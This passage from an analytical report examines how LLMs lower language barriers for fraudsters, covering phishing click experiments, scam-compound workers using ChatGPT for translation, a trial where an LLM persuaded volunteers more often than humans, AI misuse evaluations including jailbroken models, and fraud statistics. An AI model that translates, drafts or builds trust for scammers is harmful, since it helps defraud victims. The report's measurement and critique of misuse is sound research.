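Language affects each step differently. Using the victim's own language raises the first share, because people often ignore messages in a language they read poorly. The refugees who rarely clicked and the Japanese who skipped English emails were protected at this step, but fluent readers of English have little such protection to lose.

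At the second step, using the victim's own language can help or hurt the fraudster. People notice mistakes and unnatural wording more easily in their own language. The fraudster also does best by using the language the victim expects from the supposed sender. In Melanesia, people expect a fellow churchgoer to use the national language, but a customer of an American bank expects it to use English, even if the customer grew up speaking Korean.

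The third step depends on what the victim feels they owe the sender. Someone may believe that an airline's offer is genuine and still turn it down because they don't want to fly. Refusing a neighbour who needs help before Sunday is harder, and a shared language makes the sender seem like a neighbour.

An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose 20% of a group of South Koreans pay attention to a scam in English, half of those believe it, and half of the believers comply. The scam works on 5% of the group. In Korean, 80% pay attention to the same scam, but only 30% of those believe it because they spot its flaws more easily. If half of the believers again comply, the Korean version works on 12% of the group, more than twice as many as the English version, despite the group's better judgment in Korean.

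The steps also help separate the effect of LLMs from that of older software. Any readable translation removes most of the protection people get from ignoring messages in a foreign language, and fraudsters were already sending large amounts of Japanese phishing in 2020. LLMs should therefore add more at the second and third steps, where a message has to sound like the supposed sender. A fake request for help from a neighbour probably needs more natural language than a fake delivery notice, because people know how their neighbours write.

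Scammers may eventually lose part of the advantage of writing in a small language. Some of the Melanesian employees trusted the emails because they thought scammers wouldn't write in their language, and people will presumably drop that belief once such scams become common.

### From click rates to fluency uplift

A click ratio is the click rate in one language or version divided by the click rate in another. For the church email, the ratio of the national language to English was a little over 2. It can be turned into an estimate of extra victims:

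extra victims = N × p × k × (ratio − 1).

N is the number of emails that arrive, p is the click rate without AI, and k is the share of people who lose money after clicking, out of all who click. This calculation uses the click rate instead of the reply rate in the profit formula, and assumes that AI doesn't change N or k.

Suppose 10,000 people receive a fraudulent email and 2% of those who click lose money. An English version with a 14% click rate produces 28 victims, and a fluent version in the local language with a 30% click rate produces 60. If the fraudster would otherwise have written in English, the fluency uplift is 32 victims. But if the fraudster would otherwise have used older translation software, a clumsy local version with a 24% click rate would have produced 48 victims, so the uplift from the LLM is only 12.

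None of the experiments above made the second comparison, which is the relevant one for most languages today. Spero and colleagues compared English with correct text in the national language, so they measured the gain from changing language, regardless of who or what writes the text. Adding a third version, produced by 2022 translation software, would show how much of that gain could be attributed to an LLM. For a Pacific language with little training text, the older software's output might have been so poor that nearly all of the gain would be due to the LLM.

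The ratio also depends on the type of email. If a fifth of a gang's emails are personal requests with a ratio of 2, the rest are fake company notices with a ratio of 1, and both types have the same English click rate, the average ratio is 1.2. A gang that noticed the difference would send more personal requests, which would raise the average, but those requests also need names and details that an LLM's fluency doesn't supply.

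Language can also affect how many phishing emails arrive. Simulated phishing usually gets past the spam filter because the employer helps send it. When Menon and colleagues tried to send simulated phishing emails to the refugees' Gmail accounts, Google's filters flagged them. Spero and Russello point out that filters are weaker in many Pacific languages. A real fraudster would therefore probably get a larger share of emails through in those languages than in English. A click ratio measured only on emails that bypass the filter doesn't capture this advantage.

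Several steps separate a click from a financial loss. In Menon and colleagues' study, students gave away personal data after 40 of their 104 clicks. Purhonen likewise found that emails asking only for a click were more successful than those that also asked for a password. A fraudster who obtains such data must still use it to get money out of an account, past the bank's own checks.

The share of clickers who lose money may also differ between languages. People who click only because an email is in their own language could be more hesitant than those who would have clicked anyway, and might stop at the fake login page. If the 1,600 extra clicks in the example led to losses half as often as the others, the uplift over English would fall from 32 victims to 16. The uplift could also rise if a fake website in fluent local language kept more people from backing out.

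Reporting can also limit the damage, because a quick report lets a security team delete the email from everyone else's inbox. At Walmart, more than twice as many employees reported the email as clicked it, while the students in Kansas reported only 11 of 1,304 emails. A fraudster who sent identical text to both groups and got the same click rate would probably still make more money from the students.

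In BEC and romance baiting, victims don't need to click anything, and researchers can't ethically take people's money to measure how often these frauds work. Click experiments therefore mostly measure how much language matters in phishing, which is the type of fraud that depends on language least.

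## What AI models can do for fraudsters and what fraudsters do with them

Romance baiting involves weeks of chat, so LLMs should help with it more than with the single emails that most experiments on victims have tested. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed five victims and 145 scam-compound insiders between 2022 and 2025. Thirty of the insiders held more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

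### ChatGPT as an interpreter

Copying text into and out of ChatGPT was already a standard part of the work when the researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. The paper classes translating, polishing drafts and writing replies as "routine" uses, its term for those described by at least three-quarters of the 34 people interviewed in this period.

One worker told the researchers "I do not speak a single word English" and called ChatGPT "much better than google translate" because it could write in different emotional tones. Most evidence on AI and fraud lacks a comparison with older software. But someone who knows no English can't tell whether an English sentence sounds natural, so the worker may have judged by how victims reacted or repeated what managers said. The worker's reason for preferring ChatGPT was also its tone, which matters most once a message is already readable.

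Without ChatGPT, the managers could have given this worker older translation software or assigned an English speaker instead. Compounds often have workers who speak the language needed. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) cites a UN report that found people from at least 80 countries in the region's compounds. Much of the gain from ChatGPT may therefore be flexibility, since managers who can assign any worker to any market no longer have to recruit speakers for each one.

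Besides English, the paper lists Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian as languages in which ChatGPT let workers write at a native level. Each has tens of millions of speakers. If easy fluency mainly helped fraudsters enter small markets, one would expect a language like Danish or Estonian on the list too. Interviews with 34 people could easily miss a small team working in Danish, but nothing in them suggests that speakers of small languages had become a major market for the compounds.

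The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and several may have worked in the same place. We can therefore safely conclude that the practice was common, but not that every compound had adopted it.

Insiders also said that senior staff take over when it is time to get the money. This stage is short, but the staff must answer the victim's doubts quickly and convincingly. A compound that relies on ChatGPT for the weeks of small talk still needs someone who can handle this last conversation in the victim's language, with or without software.

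### A week of chat with a person and an LLM

Gressel and colleagues also tested how well an LLM could build trust by itself. Of 32 volunteers from a university community and related networks, 22 completed the trial. Each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was a program built on two LLMs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

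The LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the LLM and felt more connected to it. The LLM scored higher on scales for reliability and trust in online conversation too, but those differences could be due to chance.

With so few volunteers, chance could also explain some of the gap in compliance. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four volunteers who obeyed the human also obeyed the LLM, and about 18% of the time if nobody obeyed both. The LLM recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so the gap may also partly reflect which app some volunteers preferred.

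The paper acknowledges that the human partners were also weaker than real scammers. They worked at the university, had six hours of training, and chatted as part of their normal duties, whereas a worker in a scam compound has months of practice and faces punishment for missing a quota. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the LLM, and one described it as "a very good listener".

None of this measures fluency uplift, because everyone chatted in English and all the volunteers said they were proficient in it. The LLM seems to have done better because its replies were more attentive, an advantage it would also have over a native speaker. A trial of the language barrier would use operators who don't know the victim's language and give them translation software from 2022 in some conversations and an LLM in others.

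When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The paper attributes this to hindsight, but only about 11 would have been right by guessing, so something about the LLM must have given it away once people knew to look. LLMs tend to write more neatly than people do when they text, so a message without errors can still sound wrong. The researchers had already made the LLM's messages shorter and less polished for this reason.

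### Criminal advice and language help

The AI Security Institute's results seem to suggest the opposite. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* tested 14 LLMs with sequences of 12 prompts. Each sequence followed a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive or an identity theft from planning to expansion. The tests produced 20,088 graded answers.

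The main scale, actionability, had six levels. Level 1 was a refusal or no response, level 2 generic information, level 3 a draft that needed more work, and level 4 material ready for use. Levels 5 and 6 were for tools that could carry out tasks themselves. On this scale, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or higher. On a second scale, 67.5% of answers were refusals or offered no more than a basic web search would. Experts estimated what a search would offer, because nobody ran the searches for comparison.

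These scores reflect both the models' abilities and how often they refuse. When the institute tested models that others had modified to remove their safety training, 22.5% of answers were ready for use, four times the overall share. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and more capable ones have come out since.

The study has little bearing on fluency because it didn't compare languages and none of its levels refers to how natural a text sounds. Its prompts asked for plans, information and materials, which a scam compound already has in its playbooks and training courses. Many of the compound's workers don't know the victim's language, however. A request to translate an affectionate message contains no sign of a crime, so a model can translate very well for fraudsters even if it gives poor criminal advice. The institute concluded that text models give fairly little uplift through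 information, which could be right even if the fluency uplift is large.

### The same scams in Chinese and English

In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated scams in Chinese and English. They had LLMs play both scammer and victim in 18,648 conversations of up to ten turns, about half in each language. The conversations covered ten kinds of fraud, including fake investments, online romance and calls from supposed police officers. The researchers paired each of eight models with every other model and with itself. Two people then checked how each conversation ended.

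| Outcome | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim recognised the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No result within ten turns | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The conversation broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Most breakdowns happened because a model's safeguards stopped the conversation. Excluding breakdowns, the success rates are 5.7% in Chinese and 6.8% in English, so the small difference between the languages is partly due to safeguards.

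The choice of model mattered far more than the language. In Chinese, the success rate ranged from 0.3% with Alibaba's Qwen-Max as the scammer to 10.1% with DeepSeek-R1. Five of the eight models did better as scammers in English, and the other three did better in Chinese. The developer's home country doesn't explain the split, since Llama, an American model, did better in Chinese and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did better in English.

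The comparison can't isolate the effect of the scammer's command of the language, because the victim switched languages too. When Qwen-Max played the victim, it fell for 8.8% of the scams in Chinese and 16.5% in English. A higher success rate could come from a more convincing scammer or a more gullible victim. Yuan and colleagues also warn that their success rates don't estimate how well such scams work on people.

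The study suggests that current models can hold a scam conversation in either Chinese or English without a large loss of performance. But both languages have huge amounts of training text, so the result is weak evidence of how well models would do in Icelandic.

### The gap that older software left

However well an LLM writes, its fluency uplift depends on how badly fraudsters wrote before. By the earlier formula for extra victims, better language can add at most

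N × k × (p(native) − p(old))

victims, where p(old) is the click rate with older translation software and p(native) the rate with text by a native speaker. An LLM that writes better than the old software but worse than a native speaker adds only part of this. The figures in the following table are invented and again assume that 10,000 emails arrive (N) and that 2% of the people who click lose money (k).

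| Language | Click rate, older software | Click rate, LLM | Click rate, native speaker | Extra victims due to the LLM | Further victims a native speaker would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken by hundreds of millions | 29% | 30% | 30% | 2 | 0 |
| Small, with a fair amount of text online | 24% | 29% | 30% | 10 | 2 |
| Small, with very little text online | 14% | 18% | 30% | 8 | 24 |

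The uplift is small in the first language because the older software was already good, and limited in the third because the LLM is still poor at it. The largest uplift should therefore be in languages that models have recently become good at, which aren't necessarily the ones where older software was worst. Icelandic and Estonian probably belong in the middle row, but the gap for Icelandic may be narrower than in this example because translation apps were already good at it by about 2018.

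Multilingual benchmarks, which are standard tests of models in many languages, are a rough guide to these gaps. Some count a model's correct answers to exam questions in each language, which mainly tests understanding and knowledge. Translation benchmarks compare a model's output with a human translation, or have native speakers mark the errors. A model could do well on both kinds and still address the treasurer of a football club too formally, or change its style halfway through a month of messages. A better test for fraud would have native speakers read long chats, some written with older software, some with an LLM and some by a person, without knowing which was which.

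Published lists of supported languages are a poorer guide to how well models speak than to how well they write. Google's live-translation model supports Icelandic, Estonian and Finnish, but that doesn't mean a caller using it would sound native. But older software left a wider gap in speech than in text, because a delay of four or five seconds could ruin a call even if every word was right.

For calls in a widely spoken language, fraudsters can often hire a caller instead of using AI, so cost matters too. The survey experiment with 4,100 American adults found AI voices about as persuasive as human ones. According to SmarterArticles, it also estimated that a fraudster would lose about $27 an hour using a human caller paid the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, but would make a profit using several of the AI voices.

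These figures imply that a human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour, so a caller paid less than that would also be profitable. In Belgrade, where a call centre defrauded German speakers and Scandinavians, the average wage was about €700 a month, or roughly €4 an hour. AI's advantage over human callers in this estimate depends largely on the assumption that callers earn American wages. For Icelandic, a high wage may be the right assumption, since most native speakers live in a rich country. AI voices should save a gang the most money in languages whose speakers are nearly all well paid.

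### What AI companies can see

Much of the evidence that fraudsters use LLMs comes from the companies that run the models. *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime 2025*, the annual cybercrime report of Germany's federal criminal police (BKA), cites OpenAI and Google for the claim that criminals have been misusing their models since 2024. The AI Security Institute cites OpenAI and Anthropic for the claim that criminals use AI to profile victims and create phishing campaigns. Counting the police, the institute and the three companies as five separate sources would therefore count some of the same reports twice.

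AI companies have information that nobody else has. BKA describes how Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that attackers were using its model Claude against about 30 organisations and government agencies. The report could list the steps of the attack, from choosing targets to copying their data. This was hacking rather than fraud, but a company that finds a fraud gang among its users could also see which languages the gang uses and what it asks the model to do. It could read victims' replies too, because workers in scam compounds paste them into ChatGPT, but it usually couldn't see whether a victim paid.

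An AI company can describe the gangs it has caught, but it can't estimate how common they are without knowing how many it has missed. Of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI, 30 said they reached ChatGPT through software that hides the user's location, so a search for suspicious accounts in Cambodia or Myanmar would probably miss most such workers. Managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government and told workers to avoid Chinese models, so Chinese AI companies may have seen little of this activity. No company's records cover gangs that run a freely available model on their own computers.

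Filters also struggle to recognise this content as fraud. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting chats. One filter flagged 18.8% of the chats and the other two each flagged 2% or less, but always for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as a friendly joke that looked like harassment. One of those two caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats. Company reports based on such filters would overrepresent fraud that looks criminal and largely miss the translation of friendly chat, where LLMs probably help most with language.

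### Warnings from the police

The BKA writes that AI produces error-free text that criminals can easily translate into other languages, and that AI increases the number of attacks. In the same chapter, the BKA acknowledges that the police have no figures on the use of AI in cybercrime.

The report shows large increases in some kinds of attack, such as those that overload websites with traffic, but not in phishing or in recorded cybercrime as a whole. A consumer advice centre recorded 382,470 phishing emails in Germany in 2025, about 10% fewer than in 2024. Recorded cybercrime rose by 0.2%, to 333,922 cases. AI may still have had an effect, since people may fail to recognise or report a more convincing email. The report focuses on attacks against computer systems, so it would miss much of the fraud in which LLMs should help most, such as romance baiting. *Alarming number of cyber attacks*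 (Firstenau, 2026) gives the damage figure of more than €200 billion that made news when the report came out. That figure comes from an industry association's survey and covers cyberattacks of every kind, so it would also miss much of this fraud.

According to osna.fm's *BKA Warns of Rising, Sophisticated Foreign Cyber Threats*, BKA president Holger Münch told German newspapers that criminals were becoming more professional at phishing by using AI, and that Germany was the fourth most targeted country for online fraud. A ranking for a single period can't show what AI changed. Fraudsters already favoured Germany before LLMs, and it ranked third among the locations in fraudulent dating profiles in a 2019 study.

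Researchers who measure AI fraud by counting entries in a database of harm caused by AI may partly be counting police statements. OECD's *AI-Driven Internet Fraud Surges in Germany, Exploiting Language Barriers* is one such entry. Its summary, which an AI system wrote, says that criminals in Germany are using AI to overcome language barriers and reach new groups of victims. The only authority the summary names is the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police.

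Secondary sources differ on what a 54% increase reported by INTERPOL, the international police organisation, measures. NASCUS's *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (2026) says that the number of fraud campaigns INTERPOL tracks has risen by 54% since 2024, fueled by AI. SmarterArticles describes the same 54% as a rise in the alerts that member countries use to tell each other about suspects and methods. If SmarterArticles is right, the figure reflects police activity as well as crime, because alerts would also increase if police began to take fraud more seriously or cooperated more.

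Both articles repeat INTERPOL's finding that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional fraud. The difference may reflect which gangs adopt AI rather than how much a gang gains by adopting it. If large gangs already earned several times as much as small ones, and only the large gangs then adopted AI, fraud with AI would look far more profitable even if AI had added nothing. The figure also covers every use of AI, including fake images and cloned voices, so it doesn't measure the share due to language.

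A later INTERPOL report prompted Heute's article *Afrikanische Cyberkriminelle nehmen Europa ins Visier* (2026), whose headline means "African cybercriminals are targeting Europe". Translation could help them, but many West African fraudsters speak English or French and could already write to victims in Britain, Ireland, France and Belgium.

The more useful police statements distinguish between kinds of fraud. An official quoted by the Austrian Interior Ministry says that fraudsters who pose as police officers need good German and someone to collect the valuables in person, and that investigations often lead to Turkey. Phishers, by contrast, are all over the world. This pattern would fit if software had lowered the language barrier much more for text than for speech, but phishers would be more scattered anyway because they don't need an accomplice near the victim.

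### Translation tools for sale

The "fraud nirvana" in NASCUS's title refers to a talk that Eric Huber, who studies criminal groups for TD Bank, gave in August 2026 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Witts (2026) reported on the talk in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, and in that account Huber's claims are narrower than NASCUS's title.

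Huber demonstrated software that specialised criminal groups sell to scam gangs. One program translates for workers who may speak only one or two languages. Another, Editone, drafts replies based on a profile of the victim and an invented persona, and can clone voices. A third tracks each victim's progress through the fraud and gives workers a daily quota of people to contact. Huber stressed that these tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than run the scam by themselves.

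The existence of such products is evidence that gangs find them useful, because developers would probably stop making tools that nobody bought. The products also let gangs without technical staff use AI. Workers in the earlier interviews had to copy each message into ChatGPT and back, and a program that translates automatically removes that step. This saves little time on one message, but it adds up across dozens of conversations.

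Witts, however, gives no sales figures and doesn't say how many gangs use the tools or how well the tools translate into any language. A demonstration can't show whether victims would have lost less money if the gang had used an ordinary translation app. Huber has spent years monitoring criminals' channels on the messaging service Telegram and keeps a public glossary of their terms in English and Chinese. Sellers who advertise in other languages, or only in private, may be harder to find this way.

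The interviews, company reports and demonstrations leave little doubt that fraudsters use LLMs to translate. The evidence that this brings in more money is much weaker. The best test would be to compare a gang's takings before and after it adopted an LLM. The leaked files of the Tbilisi call centres cover the right period, running from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, to February 2025. If the files show when staff began using LLMs, researchers could check whether takings per employee then rose faster at desks where staff worked in a foreign language than at desks where they worked in their own. They could also check whether the group opened desks for new languages. But the Tbilisi staff still had to speak to victims by phone, and LLMs could do little to help with that at the time. Similar files from a scam compound, where nearly all the work is text, would allow a better test.

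## What scam reports and victim surveys can show

Researchers rarely see a gang's financial records, so most claims that fraud is growing are based on counts of victims. These counts cover whole countries, and many go back years. But hardly any include the language the fraudster used, which makes it very hard to estimate fluency uplift from them.

### What each source counts

Police forces and consumer agencies count scam reports. IC3 takes complaints about online crime from anyone, including people outside the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, combines the reports it receives directly with those from companies and other agencies. Report Fraud (formerly Action Fraud) collects reports in Britain, the National Anti-Scam Centre in Australia, and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre in Canada. These figures leave out victims who don't notice the fraud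 or don't report it.

Banks count the cases they confirm as fraud, and in some countries an industry body, such as UK Finance in Britain, adds them up. Many victims call their bank but never go to the police, so bank figures include victims missing from police records. But banks may miss victims who first move money to a cryptocurrency exchange and pay the fraudster from there. This gap could be large, since $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in reported losses in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) involved cryptocurrency.

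National crime surveys ask a sample of people what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they reported them. The main ones in English-speaking countries are the US National Crime Victimization Survey and the Crime Survey for England and Wales. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, has asked people in all member states whether they received fraudulent emails or calls.

| Source | What it counts | Language and location |
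| --- | --- | --- |
| IC3 | Complaints and losses | Asks for the suspect's address, phone number and IP address, but not for any language |
| FTC | Consumer reports, including those from other bodies | The language in which people report hints at their first language |
| Report Fraud (UK) | Reports from people and businesses | Headline totals give no language |
| National Anti-Scam Centre (Australia) | Reports to its Scamwatch service, plus data from banks and other agencies | Some figures for people from "culturally and linguistically diverse" communities |
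| Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre | Reports from victims | Whether the victim reported in English or French |
| UK Finance | Cases and losses that banks confirm | Headline totals give no language |
| National Crime Victimization Survey | Crimes that people describe to an interviewer | Interview language, in restricted data |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | The same, including fraud | Headline fraud figures give no language |
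| Eurobarometer | People's experience of fraud attempts, in occasional surveys | Country of residence, but not the language of the attempt |

The Australian, Canadian and FTC data give some information about the victim's language, which isn't always the language the fraudster used. For example, a Korean speaker in Sydney may have lost money to a scam in English or in Korean.

IC3's complaints could in principle fill this gap, because victims describe the fraud in their own words. But according to the FBI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, IC3 accepts no attachments and limits the description of the incident to 3,500 characters, which is enough to quote a short phishing email but not weeks of romance-baiting messages. The suspect's location is also unreliable, since most victims know only what the fraudster told them, and fraudsters can fake phone numbers and hide IP addresses.

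The totals therefore include some fraud in minority languages without identifying it. In November 2025 the FBI warned that criminals posing as American health insurers and Chinese police were targeting Chinese speakers in the United States. Complaints about government impersonation rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, but the published figures don't show how many of the additional complaints involved calls in Chinese.

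### How totals move without any change in fraud

Totals depend on what counts as a loss. Official and industry sources variously put Finland's fraud losses in 2024 at €62.9 million, over €84 million and over €100 million. If a fraudster tricked someone into sending €100,000, and the bank blocked €20,000 of it and later recovered another €15,000, a statistician could record the attempt (€100,000), the money that left the account (€80,000) or the final loss (€65,000). Totals may also differ in whether they include businesses or card fraud. If someone compared the lowest 2024 figure with a 2025 figure compiled the same way as the highest, losses would seem to have risen by about 60% even if nothing had changed.

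Fraud reports can also increase because an agency receives data from more sources. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion in 2024. According to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), its database gained 70 data sources during 2025, including toll authorities. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports nearly 180 sources in total, so the additions may be a large part of them. Toll authorities presumably pass on complaints about fake demands for unpaid tolls, a common kind of phishing text, so adding them could have raised the phishing count even if phishing had not increased.

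Phishing complaints to IC3 from people aged 60 and over rose almost 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from all ages fell by 36%. Phishers are unlikely to have changed their targets so completely. IC3 more likely changed how it classifies complaints or records age.

Complaints to IC3 fit the prediction that LLMs add most to frauds with long conversations. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints about romance fraud rose by 30% and those about investment fraud by 84%, while phishing complaints fell. This is weak support if part of the fall in phishing comes from reclassification. Most of the victims also live in the United States, and many fraudsters could already write to them in English before LLMs.

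### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The FBI labels a complaint as related to AI when the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It didn't record this label in earlier years, so the figures can't yet show a trend.

| Type of fraud | Complaints in 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
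| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% |
| BEC | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

These shares measure the AI use that victims noticed or suspected. Victims can sometimes recognise a cloned voice or a fake celebrity video but rarely AI-written text, so the shares probably undercount language help more than any other use of AI. All 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily, yet 97% of people who complained to IC3 about romance fraud didn't mention AI. Not all of these frauds came from compounds, but the difference is too large for complaints to be a good guide to how often scammers use AI.

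Victims' awareness of AI can also change while fraudsters' use of it stays the same. Suppose AI plays a part in half of all frauds, and 4.4% of the victims of those frauds mention it. That would produce the FBI's figure of 2.2%. If news stories about AI scams doubled the share of victims who mention it, that figure would double too, even if fraudsters used AI no more than before.

Some complaints may mention AI because it was part of the scammer's pitch, even if a person wrote every message. Fake investment schemes, for example, often promise profits from AI trading software. This could partly explain why investment fraud has the highest share in the table and accounts for $632 million of the $893 million.

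The FBI reports that total losses to investment fraud exceeded $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the loss totals, which would be the same if most investment fraud involved no AI.

The details of the count are also uncertain. Each complaint has only one type of crime, but the AI-related complaints in the FBI's breakdown by type add up to 13,496, so about 40% of all AI-related complaints are missing from the breakdown. The number of complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another.

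News reports often leave out how the FBI defines its total for AI-related losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* says victims lost nearly $893 million to "AI-enabled fraud". *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) more accurately describes the same total as losses in complaints that mentioned AI.

A larger estimate has the same weakness. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts the FBI's figures for victims who don't report, and puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Its estimates for all online crime and for AI-enabled fraud are both 7.1 times the FBI's, so it seems to have multiplied both figures by the same number. This corrects for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

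### A survey result that became attack volume

The best-known figures linking AI to fraud in particular languages come from Proofpoint's *2024 State of the Phish Report*. According to the report, BEC attacks rose in 2023 by 35% in Japan, 31% in South Korea and 29% in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Proofpoint suggests that cultural or language barriers had previously limited attacks on these countries, and that generative AI now lets attackers write convincing emails in many languages. The 29% rise that the Proofpoint executive cited in Khaleej Times is the same figure.

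The UAE figure almost certainly measures growth in the share of organisations targeted, not in the volume of attacks. Proofpoint reports that BEC attacks targeted 85% of organisations there in 2023, up from 66% in 2022, which is a relative increase of 29%. It describes other survey results in the same way. In Germany, it reports that 85% of organisations had a ransomware infection, "a 35% increase". The paragraph with the BEC figures also gives the number of attacks that Proofpoint's own systems detect each month, so a reader could easily assume the percentages came from those systems too.

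The same document lists shares for seven other countries.

| Country | Organisations targeted, 2022 | Organisations targeted, 2023 | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | 66% | 85% | +29% |
| Italy | 51% | 51% | 0% |
| Sweden | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Germany | 86% | 82% | −5% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 74% | −14% |
| Netherlands | 92% | 76% | −17% |
| Spain | 90% | 70% | −22% |
| France | 80% | 62% | −23% |

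It gives no shares for Japan or South Korea, so the same check isn't possible there. But Proofpoint lists the three rises in one sentence, so they probably come from the same survey question. If they do, at most 74% of Japanese organisations and 76% of South Korean ones reported attacks in 2022, because the reported rises would have pushed any larger share above 100%.

The samples were small. TahawulTech (2024) reports that Proofpoint surveyed 1,050 security professionals in 15 countries, which is about 70 per country if it divided them evenly. For a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error of a share p is

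1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 70 respondents, the margin of error is 11 percentage points for the 66% and 8 points for the 85%. If the earlier survey was the same size, the margin for the change between them is 14 points. The true rise in the UAE could therefore be from 5 to 33 points, or about 8% to 50% of the original share. If half of the Japanese respondents had reported attacks in 2022, a 35% rise would be 17.5 points, with a margin of 16 points.

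Chance alone would rarely produce a rise as large as the UAE's in a country chosen in advance, but the probability that at least one of 15 countries would show such a rise is about 7%. Three large rises are less likely to be due to chance, but the formula assumes random samples, and surveys of this kind usually recruit from panels of volunteers. The share in Spain fell by 20 points in a year, slightly more than the UAE's rose. Spanish companies may have received fewer attacks, or the second survey may have reached different sorts of companies. The mix of respondents could have changed in the UAE too.

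Even an accurate share of organisations attacked would be a poor measure of attack volume. If attacks hit organisations at random, the share hit at least once would be 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of attacks per organisation. A rise in the share from 66% to 85% would then mean that the average had risen from 1.08 to 1.90 attacks, an increase of 76%. But the share could rise by just as much if attackers spread the same number of attacks across more organisations.

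The pattern across countries only partly fits a falling language barrier. None of the table's six European countries where English isn't the main language saw a rise. This could be because older software already translated well into German or Spanish, while Japanese, Korean and Arabic were harder to translate into. But the UAE is a poor example of a country that language protected, because most of its residents are foreigners and many of its companies work in English. According to TahawulTech, Proofpoint scans trillions of emails at 230,000 organisations, so it could settle the question by publishing the number of BEC emails per organisation in each country and language.

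### Victims with limited English

The criminologist Fawn Ngo pointed out in Scientific American's *Cybercrime Security Gap Leaves People Who Aren’t Proficient in English Poorly Protected* that IC3's website and complaint form were available only in English. Ngo argued that IC3's annual reports were therefore incomplete and inaccurate.

Ngo's team held focus groups with 18 Spanish speakers and six Vietnamese speakers in the United States who had limited English. Only six of the 24 said they had received a phishing email in the previous year. That seems low for people who use the internet, so some had probably received phishing without recognising it. If so, a translated form would solve only part of the problem, because people don't report fraud they don't recognise.

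Twenty-four people are too few to estimate a reporting rate, and there is still little research on this group. According to Dudley, a later survey of Spanish and Vietnamese speakers by Ngo and colleagues is believed to be the first to link security habits with victimisation among internet users with limited English. *The need for a cybersecurity education program for internet users* (Ngo, Deryol and colleagues, 2024) also reported promising results from a pilot that gave such users security information, but it studied safety habits, not how often victims complain.

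The FTC takes reports in more languages than IC3 does. People can report online in English and Spanish, and can now also report by phone in languages that include Mandarin, Vietnamese, Korean, Arabic and Polish. American Community Media says this should help the agency see more clearly which scams affect which groups.

A change in the reporting rate can also look like a change in fraud, because the number of reports is the number of victims multiplied by the reporting rate. Suppose 10,000 Vietnamese speakers lose money to fraud every year, and new phone interpreters raise their reporting rate from 2% to 6%. Reports would triple from 200 to 600 while the number of victims stayed the same. An analyst who saw only the reports might conclude that AI had helped scammers defraud more Vietnamese speakers.

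LLMs could have the same effect without any help from an agency. A victim who speaks little English can describe the fraud in Vietnamese and ask a chatbot to write the complaint in English. AI then removes a language barrier for victims as well as for fraudsters, and both changes increase the number of reports. Nobody seems to have measured how many complaints people write this way. An agency could find out by asking complainants whether they used a translation tool or a chatbot.

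Complaints from abroad are even harder to interpret. In IC3's 2025 figures, Japan ranked third among foreign countries with 5,764 complaints, ahead of the United Kingdom with 4,106. Britons would find the English form easier, but they also have a well-known reporting service at home. Some complaints from Japan may come from Americans who live there, and Japanese victims may complain to the FBI when an American company or website is involved. These counts therefore don't show how common fraud is in either country.

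### What surveys have tested

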